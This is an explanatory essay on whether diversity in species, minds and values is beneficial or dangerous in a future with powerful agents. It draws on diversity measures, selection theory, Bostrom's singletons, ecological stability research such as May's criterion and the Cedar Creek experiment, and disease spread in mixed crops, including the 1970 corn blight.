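# Is Diversity Beneficial or Dangerous? Variety in Life, Minds and Values in a Future with Powerful Agents

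## What do diversity, replicators and powerful agents mean here?

A group is diverse when its members differ from one another. Ecologists study diversity in species, economists in firms and technologies, and political theorists in cultures and convictions. Much of this work treats it as valuable. A diverse population is more likely to include some members that can survive a drought, a disease or a bad idea. It is also more likely to include a member that multiplies at the expense of the rest, or one that wants to hurt them. Writers on the long-term future also disagree about whether diversity in artificial minds and in values is beneficial or dangerous.

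The same variant can protect a population and harm some of its members. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) describes experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues in which RNA molecules multiplied in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double, while a mutant that resisted the chemical took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant insured the population as a whole against the chemical, but it also threatened to replace the ordinary RNA almost entirely. In an hour of unchecked growth, the mutant would double 30 times and the ordinary type fewer than 15, which would shift the ratio between them about 42,000-fold. A tumour, another of Lewontin's examples, does harm without providing insurance. A line of cells escapes the feedback that normally stops division, competes with healthy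 cells and finally crowds them out.

### Variety, balance and disparity

The most widely applicable definition of diversity comes from science policy. *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) defines it as an attribute of any system whose elements fall into categories, with three parameters. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the elements are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are. Increasing any one of these increases diversity if the other two stay the same, but none is enough to determine diversity alone. Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a somewhat smaller number of species drawn from the insects, reptiles and mammals. An energy supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than one that draws equally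 on three more similar sources.

Take two populations of 100 members, each with four kinds. In one the split is 97, 1, 1 and 1, and in the other it is 25 of each. Variety is four in both, which hardly seems to capture the difference. The ecologist Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, recommends converting any index of diversity into an "effective number" of kinds, meaning the number of equally common kinds that would give the same reading. A common index is the sum of the squared shares, which is the chance that two random draws from the population turn up the same kind. The effective number is then one divided by that sum:

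- Uneven population: 1 / (0.97² + 0.01² + 0.01² + 0.01²) = 1 / 0.9412 ≈ 1.06
- Even population: 1 / (4 × 0.25²) = 1 / 0.25 = 4

So by this measure, the uneven population is only slightly more diverse than a population with one kind, even though it has four. Squaring the shares gives rare kinds little weight, and other measures in the same family give them more. One that weights each kind exactly by its share gives the uneven population 1.18, and one that ignores shares gives it 4 again. No measure in the family is right for every purpose, because how much a rare kind should count depends on what it can do.

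Effective numbers of this sort also leave out disparity. As van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, points out, they treat all kinds as wholly different from each other. Stirling's own formula repairs this by taking every pair of kinds, multiplying the difference between them by the share of each, and adding up the results:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

If every difference is 1, the even population scores 0.375 and the uneven one 0.029. But if the four kinds in the even population are near-duplicates, with differences of 0.1, its score drops to 0.0375, slightly above the uneven population's.

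Van Dam thinks that comparing kinds in pairs still misses something. His example, which bears on survival, uses three words of three letters each, where every pair of words has one letter in common. The words use seven different letters between them if all three share the same letter, and six if each pair shares a different one. Stirling's formula gives both sets the same score. Van Dam's measure, which is based on the letters of the whole set together, gives the seven-letter set 2.08 effective words and the six-letter set 1.89.

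Suppose a shock removes one letter and every word that contains it. The seven-letter set can lose all three words, while the six-letter set can lose at most two. The set that is more diverse by a reasonable measure is therefore more fragile. A high diversity score is weak evidence of resilience until we know what the members have in common and which shocks are likely.

### Species, minds and values

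Baum and Owe (2022), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, observe that ethical research on diversity falls almost entirely into two literatures, one on biodiversity and one on social attributes such as race, gender and culture. They also stress that diversity is a property of groups. A frog by itself has a height and a weight but no diversity (leaving aside the microbes in its gut), while a frog and a human together have some diversity.

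For questions about the future, a more useful division is between species, minds and methods, and values. Diversity of species covers kinds of living thing and the genetic differences among them. Diversity of minds and methods covers differences in how agents perceive, reason and solve problems. Diversity of values covers differences in what agents want for its own sake and how they trade those wants off against each other.

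A group can easily have one of these kinds of diversity without the others. A gang of bank robbers might include a locksmith, a driver, a forger and a former bank clerk. Their methods vary, but they belong to one species and all want the money. They will probably find more ways into the vault than four locksmiths would, so their variety makes them more dangerous to the bank. Four rival governments, on the other hand, might each run a copy of the same AI program, instructed to pursue that government's interests. The copies have conflicting goals, but they share any flaw in the program's reasoning, and an attack that fools one will probably fool the rest.

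Evidence about one kind of diversity therefore needs an argument before it supports a claim about another. An experiment on mixed grassland, for example, is not direct evidence about mixed moral convictions. Varied methods help a team find a better answer only to the extent that its members agree on what makes an answer better, so the case for varied methods may even presuppose some agreement in values. The phrase "the same values" can also mislead, because people sometimes fight precisely because they want the same kind of thing, as two kings do when each wants to rule the same city.

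### Selection and replicators

Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies become a larger share of the population. Lewontin says it requires that individuals differ, that the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and that parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, notes that the last condition is a little too strict. If tall individuals have more children and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting the number of children. The conditions for natural selection are usually summarized as variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction.

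Very little in these conditions is specific to biology. Lewontin doesn't specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he says explicitly that cultural inheritance would do. The variants also don't have to compete for anything scarce. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster.

Godfrey-Smith gives an example in which one type comes to dominate a population only because it reproduces sooner. Every individual of type A and type B splits into two offspring of its own type, so all individuals have the same number of offspring. But A splits after one day and B after two. If the types start in equal numbers, after ten days each original A has 1,024 descendants and each original B has 32. Type A then makes up 97% of the population, and the effective number of kinds has fallen from 2 to about 1.06.

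This simple kind of selection uses up the variety it acts on. But under frequency-dependent selection, a variant's advantage changes as it becomes more common, and if rarity is an advantage, several variants can persist together. Lewontin mentions the self-sterility genes of tobacco plants, which stop pollen from fertilising plants that carry the same version of the gene. Few plants block pollen carrying a rare version, so that version spreads until all versions are equally common.

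The winning replicator need not benefit the population, either. Lewontin describes genes in house mice that get into more than their fair share of successful sperm, although some of them make animals with two copies sterile. In a small population, a gene that causes this sterility can take over completely, and then both the population and the gene die out.

Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" as a more general term than "gene". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", which includes a page copied on a photocopier. A narrower definition is more useful for thinking about danger. In this sense, a replicator is anything that makes copies of itself which inherit its traits, such as a gene, a cell, a virus or a computer program. Dawkins named three properties that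 matter for a replicator's success: longevity (how long the type lasts through its copies), fecundity (how many copies it makes) and copy-fidelity (how accurate the copies are).

Godfrey-Smith argues, against Dawkins, that natural selection can happen without replicators, and his argument seems right. Selection requires offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble random members of the population, which can be true even when copying is poor. People pass their values on to children and pupils with a good deal of distortion, so a value system may not count as a replicator, but selection can still act on it if its holders have more children or win more converts.

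### Singletons and multipolar worlds

How much any of this matters depends partly on who can overrule whom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. In a multipolar world, several independent agents hold power and none can overrule the rest.

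A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, even if the machine did little except enforce a few background rules. Bostrom also counts cases with no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, those cultures and their common values would together make up an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code that tells its followers to favour one another would also count, if enough people followed it that everyone else had reason to join. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

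Bostrom's definition allows a singleton to be diverse and a multipolar world to be uniform. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton with a single goal might deliberately develop a variety of methods within itself because that helped it reach the goal. A multipolar world could consist of a few rival powers that think alike, train their officials alike and make the same mistakes. In Bostrom's account, every singleton is able to solve global coordination problems, but whether that is reason enough to want one is a separate dispute.

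### What powerful agents change

A powerful agent is a person, group, state or AI system that can shape or destroy much of the future. Most of what biologists know about diversity comes from populations without powerful agents, and there are several reasons to expect the lessons to change when such agents are present.

A program can copy itself as fast as hardware allows, with its goals intact, whereas humans take decades to raise a generation, whose values drift from those of their elders. In Godfrey-Smith's example, two types start in equal numbers, but one has half the generation time of the other. After ten generations of the faster type, the population is close to a monoculture, meaning that its members are nearly alike in the trait that matters. If agents can copy themselves in hours, a small early lead could settle the make-up of a population before anyone has decided whether they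 want that result.

Powerful agents can also design their successors instead of waiting for mutations. Godfrey-Smith argues that natural selection can still work on directed variation, even variation intended to be adaptive, though it then explains less of the outcome. If designers build whatever will win, a competition that none of them designed still shapes what they build. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the worrying result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He gives the rise of agriculture as a past example. Unlike genes, however, an agent that foresees this problem can try to build successors that keep its values.

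The last change is reach, or how much one member can affect the others. Averages describe a population well when each member has a small effect, but the extremes matter more when one member can affect everyone. If the members of the earlier population, split 97, 1, 1 and 1, are trees, the three odd ones make little difference to how the forest works, and an effective number of 1.06 is a fair description. If they are agents who can each release a lethal virus, the three odd ones may be the only members worth worrying about, and a measure that nearly ignores them is the wrong one to use.

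### Good or safe?

Whether diversity is good and whether it is safe are different questions, and people who seem to disagree about diversity are sometimes answering different ones. Stirling separates measuring diversity from judging its value. In his framework, the value of a system is the value of its elements considered individually plus a term for diversity and other properties of the mix, and that term can be negative. He adds that deliberately diversifying means backing options one rates below the best, and that it usually sacrifices some standardisation and economies of scale.

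Safety is about avoiding catastrophe, such as extinction or a war that nobody recovers from. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill explores a complementary way to improve the future, which is to make it better if catastrophe does not come. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the claim that, without serious efforts to aim for the best, only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value. If this is right, a civilisation could survive for a billion years and still waste nearly all of its opportunities. The paper does not conclude that great futures are improbable, because people can aim for them, just as they build many aircraft even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one.

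A stable singleton with mediocre values would be safe in this sense without being good. A world of many flourishing cultures, each able to destroy all the others, might be very good while it lasted. Adding another value system to those that share power could make it more likely both that someone in charge cares about what really matters and that someone in charge starts a war. Whether diversity is valuable for its own sake is a separate question, and it could be valuable in this way even in a world where it was dangerous.

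## Does biological diversity make ecosystems more stable?

Ecologists have argued for about seventy years over whether communities with many species are more stable than communities with few. Dunne's *Diversity/Complexity/Stability* traces the belief that "complexity begets stability" back at least to 1880. Robert MacArthur and Charles Elton gave reasons for it in the 1950s, but in 1972 Robert May published a mathematical result that suggested the opposite. Field experiments have since supported a qualified version of the old belief, for a different kind of stability than May studied.

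### Elton and MacArthur

MacArthur (1955), in *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability*, reasoned from food webs, the networks of who eats whom. Suppose one species becomes unusually scarce. If its predators have plenty of other prey, they can switch, which keeps their own numbers up and takes pressure off the scarce species. If a species becomes unusually common, a large number of predators can share the surplus. MacArthur therefore measured stability by how many routes energy can take up through the web:

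S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the energy that takes route i. A web with a single route scores 0, and one with four equally used routes scores log 4. (The score is the logarithm of the effective number defined earlier, with routes in place of kinds.) MacArthur thought Arctic populations vary so much because the Arctic has too few species to provide many routes, even if every animal eats a wide diet.

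But he chose his measure of stability partly because it rises with the number of links, so it can't test whether more links bring more stability. He also assumed that each population follows its food supply, which rules out predators that eat too much of their prey and then starve. From that and two other assumptions, he proved that populations settle at constant levels whatever the food web looks like.

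Elton's case was empirical. Simberloff and Ricciardi (2020), in *Foreword to Chapter Eight*, set out the six reasons he gave in his 1958 book on biological invasions:

- Mathematical models with one predator and one prey fluctuate drastically.
- In the laboratory, it is hard to keep one predator and one prey species from going extinct.
- Invaders devastate islands more than continents.
- Invasions and pest outbreaks happen mostly on farmland, which has few species.
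- Tropical forests, which have many species, seemed to have few outbreaks.
- Canadian orchards sprayed with DDT and a fungicide suffered new pests, because the spraying also killed those pests' natural enemies.

This list is weaker than it looks. The models and laboratory experiments show that very small systems are fragile, but not whether adding species would help. Farmland differs from wild land in many ways besides its number of species. For example, many crops are foreign plants that arrived without their natural enemies. Elton later withdrew the claim about tropical forests. The orchards are better evidence, but they show the harm done by losing the particular species that ate the pests, more than by having fewer species in general.

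### May's condition

May, a physicist by training, asked what would happen in an ecosystem put together at random. Take S species at equilibrium, each of which would recover from a disturbance at a rate of 1 if it were alone. Let each pair of species interact with probability C, which ecologists call the connectance. Draw the strength of every interaction at random, with positive and negative effects equally likely and a typical size of σ. Then disturb the populations slightly and see whether the disturbance dies away. For a large number of species, May found that it almost certainly does if

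σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly does not if the left-hand side is above 1.

The square root appears because the effects of other species partly cancel. About SC others affect each species, and because each effect is as likely to be positive as negative, their sum is typically about σ√(SC), not σSC. A species' own tendency to recover has size 1, so a disturbance can grow if the combined effects are larger than that. The proof uses the eigenvalues of the interaction matrix, which give the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or shrink. In a large random system, the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius σ√(SC) centred on −1, and the system becomes unstable when the disc extends past zero.

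With a connectance of 0.1, a community of 100 species is stable if the typical interaction strength is below 0.32. Quadrupling the number of species to 400 halves that limit to 0.16.

May's result is about the danger of having many strong connections, rather than the danger of variety. The number of species matters here only through SC, the average number of partners each species has. In the community of 100 species, each has about ten partners. If each of 400 species also had ten, connectance would be 0.025 and the permitted strength would still be 0.32. The condition also contains no measure of how different the species are, so it would apply equally to 400 identical machines connected at random.

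### What a random network leaves out

Interactions in real food webs are not random. If hares become more common, lynx have more to eat and multiply, and the extra lynx then reduce the number of hares. The two species' effects on each other have opposite signs, which tends to damp disturbances. In May's model, effects have opposite signs only by chance. *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* (2011) shows that if all the interactions in a community are between predator and prey, the limit on σ√(SC) rises from 1 to about 2.75. If σ is 0.5 and connectance is 0.1, the random community crosses its limit at 40 species and the predator–prey community at 304.

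The arrangement of the links between species matters too. May compared 12-species communities that each had about 15% of all possible links. Essentially none were stable when the links were scattered at random, but 35% were stable when the links were confined to three separate blocks of four species.

Real food webs seem to have enough of this kind of structure to cancel the effect of size. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* analysed 116 food webs from around the world and found that stability was not associated with the number of species, the connectance or the strength of interactions. The webs were more stable than random ones because the effects of predators on prey were correlated with the effects of prey on predators, and because a large share of the interactions were weak.

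May's calculation starts at an equilibrium, but as *Higher-order interactions in random Lotka-Volterra communities* (2024) points out, he did not state how the community reached it. In real communities, species that could not live with their neighbours have probably died out already, so the surviving species in a forest are hardly a random sample.

Theorists still disagree about how much of May's warning remains once models include such features. *Higher-order interactions in random Lotka-Volterra communities* concludes from extensions of his criterion that the numbers change but some bound on complexity remains. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) argues that even random systems with no special structure can become more stable as they grow. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) sensibly suggests treating May's result as a reason to look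 for the structures that keep real ecosystems stable. A community's size alone doesn't determine whether it is stable.

### The insurance effect

May's kind of stability requires every population to return to its equilibrium. A farmer who grows hay cares instead about how much the total yield varies from year to year. There is a simple reason to expect diversity to reduce that variation.

Suppose n species contribute equally to a total, each fluctuates with the same variance, and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Then the variance of their average, as a fraction of the variance of one species, is

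1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ

To derive this, add up the n species. The variance of their sum contains n terms for single species, each equal to one species' variance, and n(n − 1) terms for pairs, each ρ times as large. Dividing by n² turns the sum into an average and gives the formula. It produces these values:

| Number of species | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
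| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 95% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 62.5% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 55% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 21% | 50.5% | 90% |

Ten species that fluctuate independently cut the variance to 10% of what it would be with one species. If the correlation between their fluctuations, ρ, is 0.5, the variance falls only to 55%, and adding another ninety species reduces it only to 50.5%. It can never fall below a fraction ρ of the single-species variance. When fluctuations are highly correlated, adding one species that responds differently therefore helps much more than adding dozens that respond like the rest.

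Averaging does not require the species to interact, but ecologists often mean something stronger by insurance. *Ecological strategies shape the insurance potential of biodiversity* describes one version, in which species that look redundant in ordinary years grow more when the dominant species does badly. This makes the correlations between species negative. With ten species, a correlation of only −1/9 between each pair would completely cancel the fluctuations in the total.

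### The Cedar Creek experiment

*Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment* (Tilman, Reich and Knops, 2006) describes the best-known field test, at Cedar Creek in Minnesota. In 1994 and 1995, researchers sowed 168 plots, each 9 metres square, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species of perennial plants, picking the species for each plot at random from a pool of 18. This design avoids a problem with Elton's comparisons, where places with more species also differed in other ways. Workers weeded the plots three or four times a year, burned them every spring, and clipped and weighed strips of vegetation every August from 1996 to 2005. Growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold over those years, so the plots experienced a wide range of conditions.

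Tilman and colleagues defined a plot's stability as its average biomass over time divided by the standard deviation of that biomass. On average, plots with 16 species were about 70% more stable than plots with one. But the more species the researchers planted in a plot, the more each species' biomass fluctuated relative to its own average.

These two findings are compatible. Tilman and colleagues found that the variance of a species' biomass rose as the 1.6th power of its mean. If the exponent were 2, rare and common species would fluctuate equally relative to their means, and the formula above would apply unchanged. If it were 1, dividing a plot among independent species would not make its total biomass more stable. With an exponent of 1.6, dividing a fixed total biomass equally among 16 independent species reduces the variance of the total to 19% of what it would be with one species (16^−0.6),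 which makes the plot about 130% more stable. But each species is only 57% as stable as it would be if it had the plot to itself (16^−0.2). Both effects occur because each species has less biomass. The measured gain of 70% is well below 130%, which is unsurprising because species in real plots are unequally abundant and share the same weather.

The experiment supported two causes of greater stability, averaging and the higher productivity of plots with more species. From 2001 to 2005, plots with 16 species had 180% more biomass than plots with one, which raises stability if fluctuations do not grow in proportion. The researchers also tested whether species in richer plots offset each other's bad years more, and found no evidence that they did. Cedar Creek therefore supports the weak form of insurance, in which fluctuations average out, but provides little support for the idea that species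 compensate for one another's declines.

### Later evidence

Most later work agrees that diversity steadies total biomass. The effect can also grow over time, as Wagg, Roscher and colleagues (2022) report in *Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment*. Tilman and colleagues had already seen a hint of this at Cedar Creek, where the effect of species number was stronger in the second five years than in the first.

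The recent study *Reconciling links between diversity and population stability across global plant communities* describes diversity's effect on total productivity as widely accepted, but adds that it may be weaker in nature than in experiments. Experimenters vary the number of species independently of soil, climate and grazing, whereas in nature they all vary together, and any of those three may matter more than the number of species.

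The effect of diversity on single species is still in dispute. *Reconciling links* treats it as an open question, and *Diversity Promotes Temporal Stability across Levels of Ecosystem Organization in Experimental Grasslands* contradicts Cedar Creek. It reports an earlier experiment that tracked 42 variables and found that populations became steadier too. The Cedar Creek result, in which diversity made the ecosystem steadier but its individual species less steady, is therefore not a law of nature. It comes from one careful experiment, though there is a simple explanation for why it would often happen.

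Studies of more than one level of the food chain complicate the picture further. *Scaling biodiversity-stability relationships from populations to meta-communities across trophic levels* describes a large forest experiment in which the diversity of plant-eating animals did a lot to stabilize the plants, while the plants' effects on the animals were much smaller. In *Ecosystem stability relies on diversity difference between trophic levels*, Liu, Hu and Gore (2024) argue that we should look at how diversity differs between levels rather than at total diversity. They found that ecosystems are least stable when the levels are similarly diverse, and more stable when one level is much more diverse than another, whichever level that is. If they are right, adding species can make an ecosystem less stable by making its levels more similar in diversity.

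### Objections

One objection is that the main result is trivial. In 1998, Doak and colleagues argued in *The statistical inevitability of stability-diversity relationships in community ecology* that if stability means steady totals, it will essentially always rise with diversity because of averaging. Experiments that find the relationship may therefore reflect averaging more than ecology. This is largely correct, but the effect is still useful, just as investors benefit from spreading their money across companies even though that benefit is statistical. The size of the benefit also has to be measured, since it depends on the correlations between species and on how variance scales with abundance.

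A more damaging suggestion is that a few dominant species may cause most of the apparent effect of diversity. Cedar Creek's design makes this hard to rule out. A plot with 16 species from a pool of 18 has an 89% chance of including any particular species, whereas a plot with one species has about a 6% chance. An unusually productive or steady species would therefore be in most of the 16-species plots but few of the monocultures. In *Diversity and Productivity in a Long-Term Grassland Experiment* (2001), Tilman, Reich and colleagues replied that a few productive species could not fully explain the results, because many of the diverse plots produced more than the best monoculture did. This is a good reply for productivity but a less complete one for stability, because a plot can produce more than any monoculture and still owe its steadiness to one or two species.

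Evidence from elsewhere partly supports the objection. *Dual mechanisms regulate ecosystem stability under decade-long warming and hay harvest* followed a grassland through 15 years of experimental warming and mowing. Its stability depended mainly on the biomass of the dominant group of grasses, and less on biodiversity. The number of species in a field can be a poor guide to its stability if one group makes up most of the vegetation.

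Each extra species also brings less benefit than the last. If species fluctuate independently, going from one to two removes half the variance, while going from ten to eleven removes less than one percentage point of the original amount. Someone who wants a steady supply of hay could stop at a dozen well-chosen grasses and lose very little. The usual argument for having more is that we rarely want only hay or know which shock is coming. Species that help in a drought may be useless in a flood, so preparing for every possible shock would require more species. That is a reasonable argument for keeping species that respond differently to at least one shock, but not for adding species indiscriminately.

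*Linking biodiversity and ecosystems* calls stability a "meta-concept" because it covers so many different properties. An ecosystem can be good at resisting a shock, good at recovering from it, or steady over the long run, and diversity need not help with all of these. *Quantifying the net effect of biodiversity on ecological stability* reports that more species made plant communities less resistant to experimental drought. In microbial communities, more species lowered resistance to warming but raised stability over time. One proposed explanation for the lower resistance is that fast-growing species tend to tolerate disturbance badly, so a species-rich, productive community loses more when disturbed.

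Tilman and colleagues discuss a drought experiment in which the result depends on how stability is measured. After eight weeks of drought, diverse plots and plots with few species had lost the same proportion of their biomass. The diverse plots had started with more biomass, so they lost more in total, which the original researchers counted as lower resistance. Tilman and colleagues think a long record is the better test because it combines resistance with recovery. This seems right for a farmer who can store hay from one year to the next, but not for one who needs this year's hay to keep animals alive through the winter.

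### Carrying the result over

Averaging is arithmetic, so it could work for societies and artificial agents as well as it does for grass. But it depends on conditions that plots of grass easily meet and that societies and agents may not meet at all.

The members' responses to a shock have to differ. Ecologists call this "response diversity", and *Combining field experiments and predictive models* lists it as a requirement for insurance effects. If a hundred companies rely on the same data centre, a fire there can disrupt all of them at once. Similarly, a fault in one program can affect every AI agent that runs a copy of it. Shared errors of judgment and shared vulnerability to disease raise further problems. Correlations also depend on the type of shock. Two crops might fluctuate independently in ordinary years but both die in a severe frost, so a low correlation measured in ordinary years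 can understate the risk of losing both.

The members also need a shared function that they can take over from each other. Different grasses can replace one another as sources of hay, but a hospital's nine surgeons can't replace its only anaesthetist. Ideally, a group's members can do the same job but have different weaknesses, which is a much narrower requirement than being different. Taking over also requires spare capacity, and a society that runs everything at full capacity may have none. Even at Cedar Creek, where plants were free to grow into space left by others, the researchers found no sign that plots with more species compensated better.

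Differences in values make a shared function less likely. If the harvest fails in one country and succeeds in another, the average may look steady, but people in the first will still go hungry if the second refuses to sell them its surplus. The insurance effect therefore carries over more easily to varied methods than to varied values. It also matters whether anyone is harmed when a part does badly. A farmer loses nothing when one grass replaces another, but if the parts are countries, or agents whose welfare counts, a steadier total could come with worse disasters for its members.

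Finally, the harm a member can do has to be roughly limited to its own share of the total. When a grass fails, the plot loses only that grass's biomass, as the variance formula assumes. But a failing bank can bring down the banks that lent to it, so the number and strength of connections matter, as in May's model. Dunne lists a 2011 paper on this subject by May and Andrew Haldane, *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems*.

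Banks also illustrate how variety at one level can remove it at another. Suppose there are ten banks and ten kinds of loan. If each bank specialises in a different kind, each is risky, but a collapse in one kind ruins only one bank, so long as the others haven't lent to it. If every bank instead holds a tenth of each kind, each is safer on its own, but all ten hold the same portfolio, so any loss large enough to ruin one bank will also ruin the others.

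## When does diversity stop a harmful replicator, and when does it fail to?

A drought damages each plant in a field separately, whereas a disease spreads from one plant to the next. Averaging losses across different plants therefore gives little protection against a disease, but variety can still help by leaving too few plants it can infect for it to keep spreading.

### The spread threshold

Epidemiologists measure how well a pathogen spreads by its reproduction number, the average number of new infections each infection causes. The same measure applies to any replicator if we count the new copies each copy causes. Each generation is larger than the last when this number is above 1 and smaller when it is below 1, so a replicator that stays below 1 dies out.

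If a pathogen has a reproduction number of 3 in a population where it can infect every host, one case leads to 3, then 9, then 27. If the hosts instead come in four equally common types that mix freely, and the pathogen can infect only one type, each case still reaches three hosts on average, but three quarters of them are the wrong type. The reproduction number falls to 3 × ¼ = 0.75, so 100 cases cause 75 new ones, then 56, then 42, until none are left. A generalist that can infect all four types still has a reproduction number of 3 and spreads as it would in a monoculture. The protection therefore depends on infection being to some degree specific to the type of host, an assumption that *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model* states explicitly.

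More generally, if the reproduction number is R when every host is suitable, it falls to Rs when only a share s of them are. The pathogen spreads only if s is greater than 1/R. Vaccination works the same way, so when R is 3, immunity in just over two thirds of the population is enough to end an outbreak. In both cases, some hosts that could catch the disease escape it because their neighbours can't pass it on.

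The same reasoning gives the size of an epidemic. Let z be the share of susceptible hosts that have caught the disease by the end. In the standard model, each susceptible host receives Rsz infectious contacts on average and escapes all of them with probability e^(−Rsz), so

z = 1 − e^(−Rsz)

When R is 3, a pathogen that can infect only one type does this much damage:

| Equally common host types | Reproduction number | Share of all hosts infected |
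|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 94% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 29% |
| 3 | 1 | close to 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | close to 0 |

Going from one type to two halves the number of suitable hosts but cuts infections by more than two thirds.

How evenly the population is divided among types matters as well as how many types there are. If the four types made up 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the population, a specialist on the common type would have a reproduction number of 2.1, and a specialist on a rare type would have 0.3. When nobody knows which specialist will arrive, the share of the most common type is a better guide to the danger than the number of types.

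The hosts also have to mix for diversity to stop a pathogen. Suppose half of each host's contacts are with its own type and half are with hosts drawn at random from the whole population. Then 62.5% of an infected host's contacts are suitable, the reproduction number is 1.875, and the pathogen spreads. In this example it spreads whenever hosts reserve more than one contact in nine for their own type. A district that grows four varieties of wheat in separate fields has this problem, because a fungus can spread within each field as it would in any monoculture.

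Diversity can also make outbreaks more likely. *Genetic resistance and specificity in sister taxa of Daphnia* cites Van Baalen and Beekman's argument that genetically diverse hosts are open to a larger range of parasites. Suppose R is 5, and a pathogen arrives that can infect one of four host types, picked at random. A uniform population has a three-in-four chance of escaping, but if it is susceptible, the pathogen infects 99% of it. An equal mix of the four types has an outbreak every time, because R is still above 1 (5 × ¼ = 1.25), but each outbreak reaches only about 9% of hosts. On average, the pathogen infects 25% of the uniform population and 9% of the mixed one, so mixing is usually better. But if any outbreak would be ruinous, the uniform population is safer.

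### The corn blight of 1970

To make hybrid corn seed, producers cross two inbred lines and have to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves. Workers used to do this by pulling off the pollen-bearing tassels by hand. Plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which corn inherits only through the mother, produce no pollen, so they made this work unnecessary.

By 1970 most American hybrid seed carried this cytoplasm. A new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight was extremely virulent on it, and the resulting epidemic destroyed about 16% of the US corn crop, according to *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024). That loss would be about $8 billion today. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) gives an estimate of 15%.

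AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* quotes a warning from the spring of 1970 by Art Hooker, one of the Illinois scientists who later identified the cause. Hooker acknowledged that seed producers used many different inbred lines, which made the hybrids genetically variable. But American corn varied little in its cytoplasm, so it was close to a monoculture for this fungus. A small trial in Wisconsin had already shown how much cytoplasm mattered for a related disease, yellow leaf blight. UW–Madison Plant Pathology (2025) describes how Deane Arny and a colleague planted two inbreds that differed only in their cytoplasm. The one with Texas cytoplasm was susceptible and the other was resistant.

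Nobody seems to have chosen this uniformity for its own sake. Pataky, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, attributes it to a series of technical changes that each solved a production problem. There was also time to notice the danger. According to Bruns, scientists found the new form of the fungus in the Philippines in 1961, eight years before it first appeared in the Corn Belt. In *The Corn Blight Problem*, a report from the time, Bauer describes the blight as a minor disease in the United States until 1969.

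The epidemic lasted only one year. Seed producers still had corn with ordinary cytoplasm, though hardly any farmer was growing it, and they could go back to using it. A crop can recover from such a failure if someone has kept the alternatives and can multiply them quickly enough.

### Mixed fields

The corn blight is a single case, and other diseases may have spread through uniform crops without doing enough damage to be remembered. Experiments that compare mixed and unmixed fields are better evidence. In a well-known experiment on rice blast, a fungal disease, Zhu and colleagues (2000) planted a highly valued but susceptible glutinous variety between rows of a resistant hybrid. Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, whose scientists took part, reports that blast was 94% less severe and that the yield of the glutinous variety rose by 89%.

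Both figures compare glutinous rice in the mixture with the same variety grown by itself. The experiment shows that resistant neighbours can protect susceptible plants, as the threshold predicts. It doesn't show that a mixture does better than a field of only resistant hybrids, which would also have had little blast. The mixture let farmers grow a variety they wanted without losing much of it to disease.

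Most mixtures have smaller effects. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, cite an earlier analysis of 11 studies in which mixing wheat varieties reduced stem rust by 28% on average, although some mixtures had more rust than the single varieties. They report an average yield gain of only 2–4% across a broader range of crops.

Their own meta-analysis covers 102 studies and 81 pairings of host and parasite. The studies fall into three groups:

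- **Experiments on crops:** mixtures had about half as much disease as monocultures. The reduction was 51% when Gibson and Nguyen averaged over experiments and 42% when they averaged over studies.
- **Experiments on other hosts:** genetic diversity reduced parasitism by about 18%. Many of these hosts were social insects or water fleas.
- **Surveys of wild populations:** there was no consistent relationship. The average correlation between diversity and parasitism was −0.03, with strong correlations in both directions.

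Gibson and Nguyen had expected diversity to have a larger effect in crops than in wild populations. Breeders often base a crop's resistance on a single gene with a large effect. They also know in advance which varieties resist what, so they can choose a mixture that works, whereas no one chooses the mixture in a wild population.

In wild populations, diversity and parasites may each affect the other. If parasites spread more easily among similar hosts, uniform populations should have more parasites. But parasites that do well on common types also give rare types an advantage (the frequency-dependent selection described earlier), so a population with many parasites may become more diverse. These two effects push the correlation in opposite directions, so an average of zero doesn't show that diversity gives no protection in the wild.

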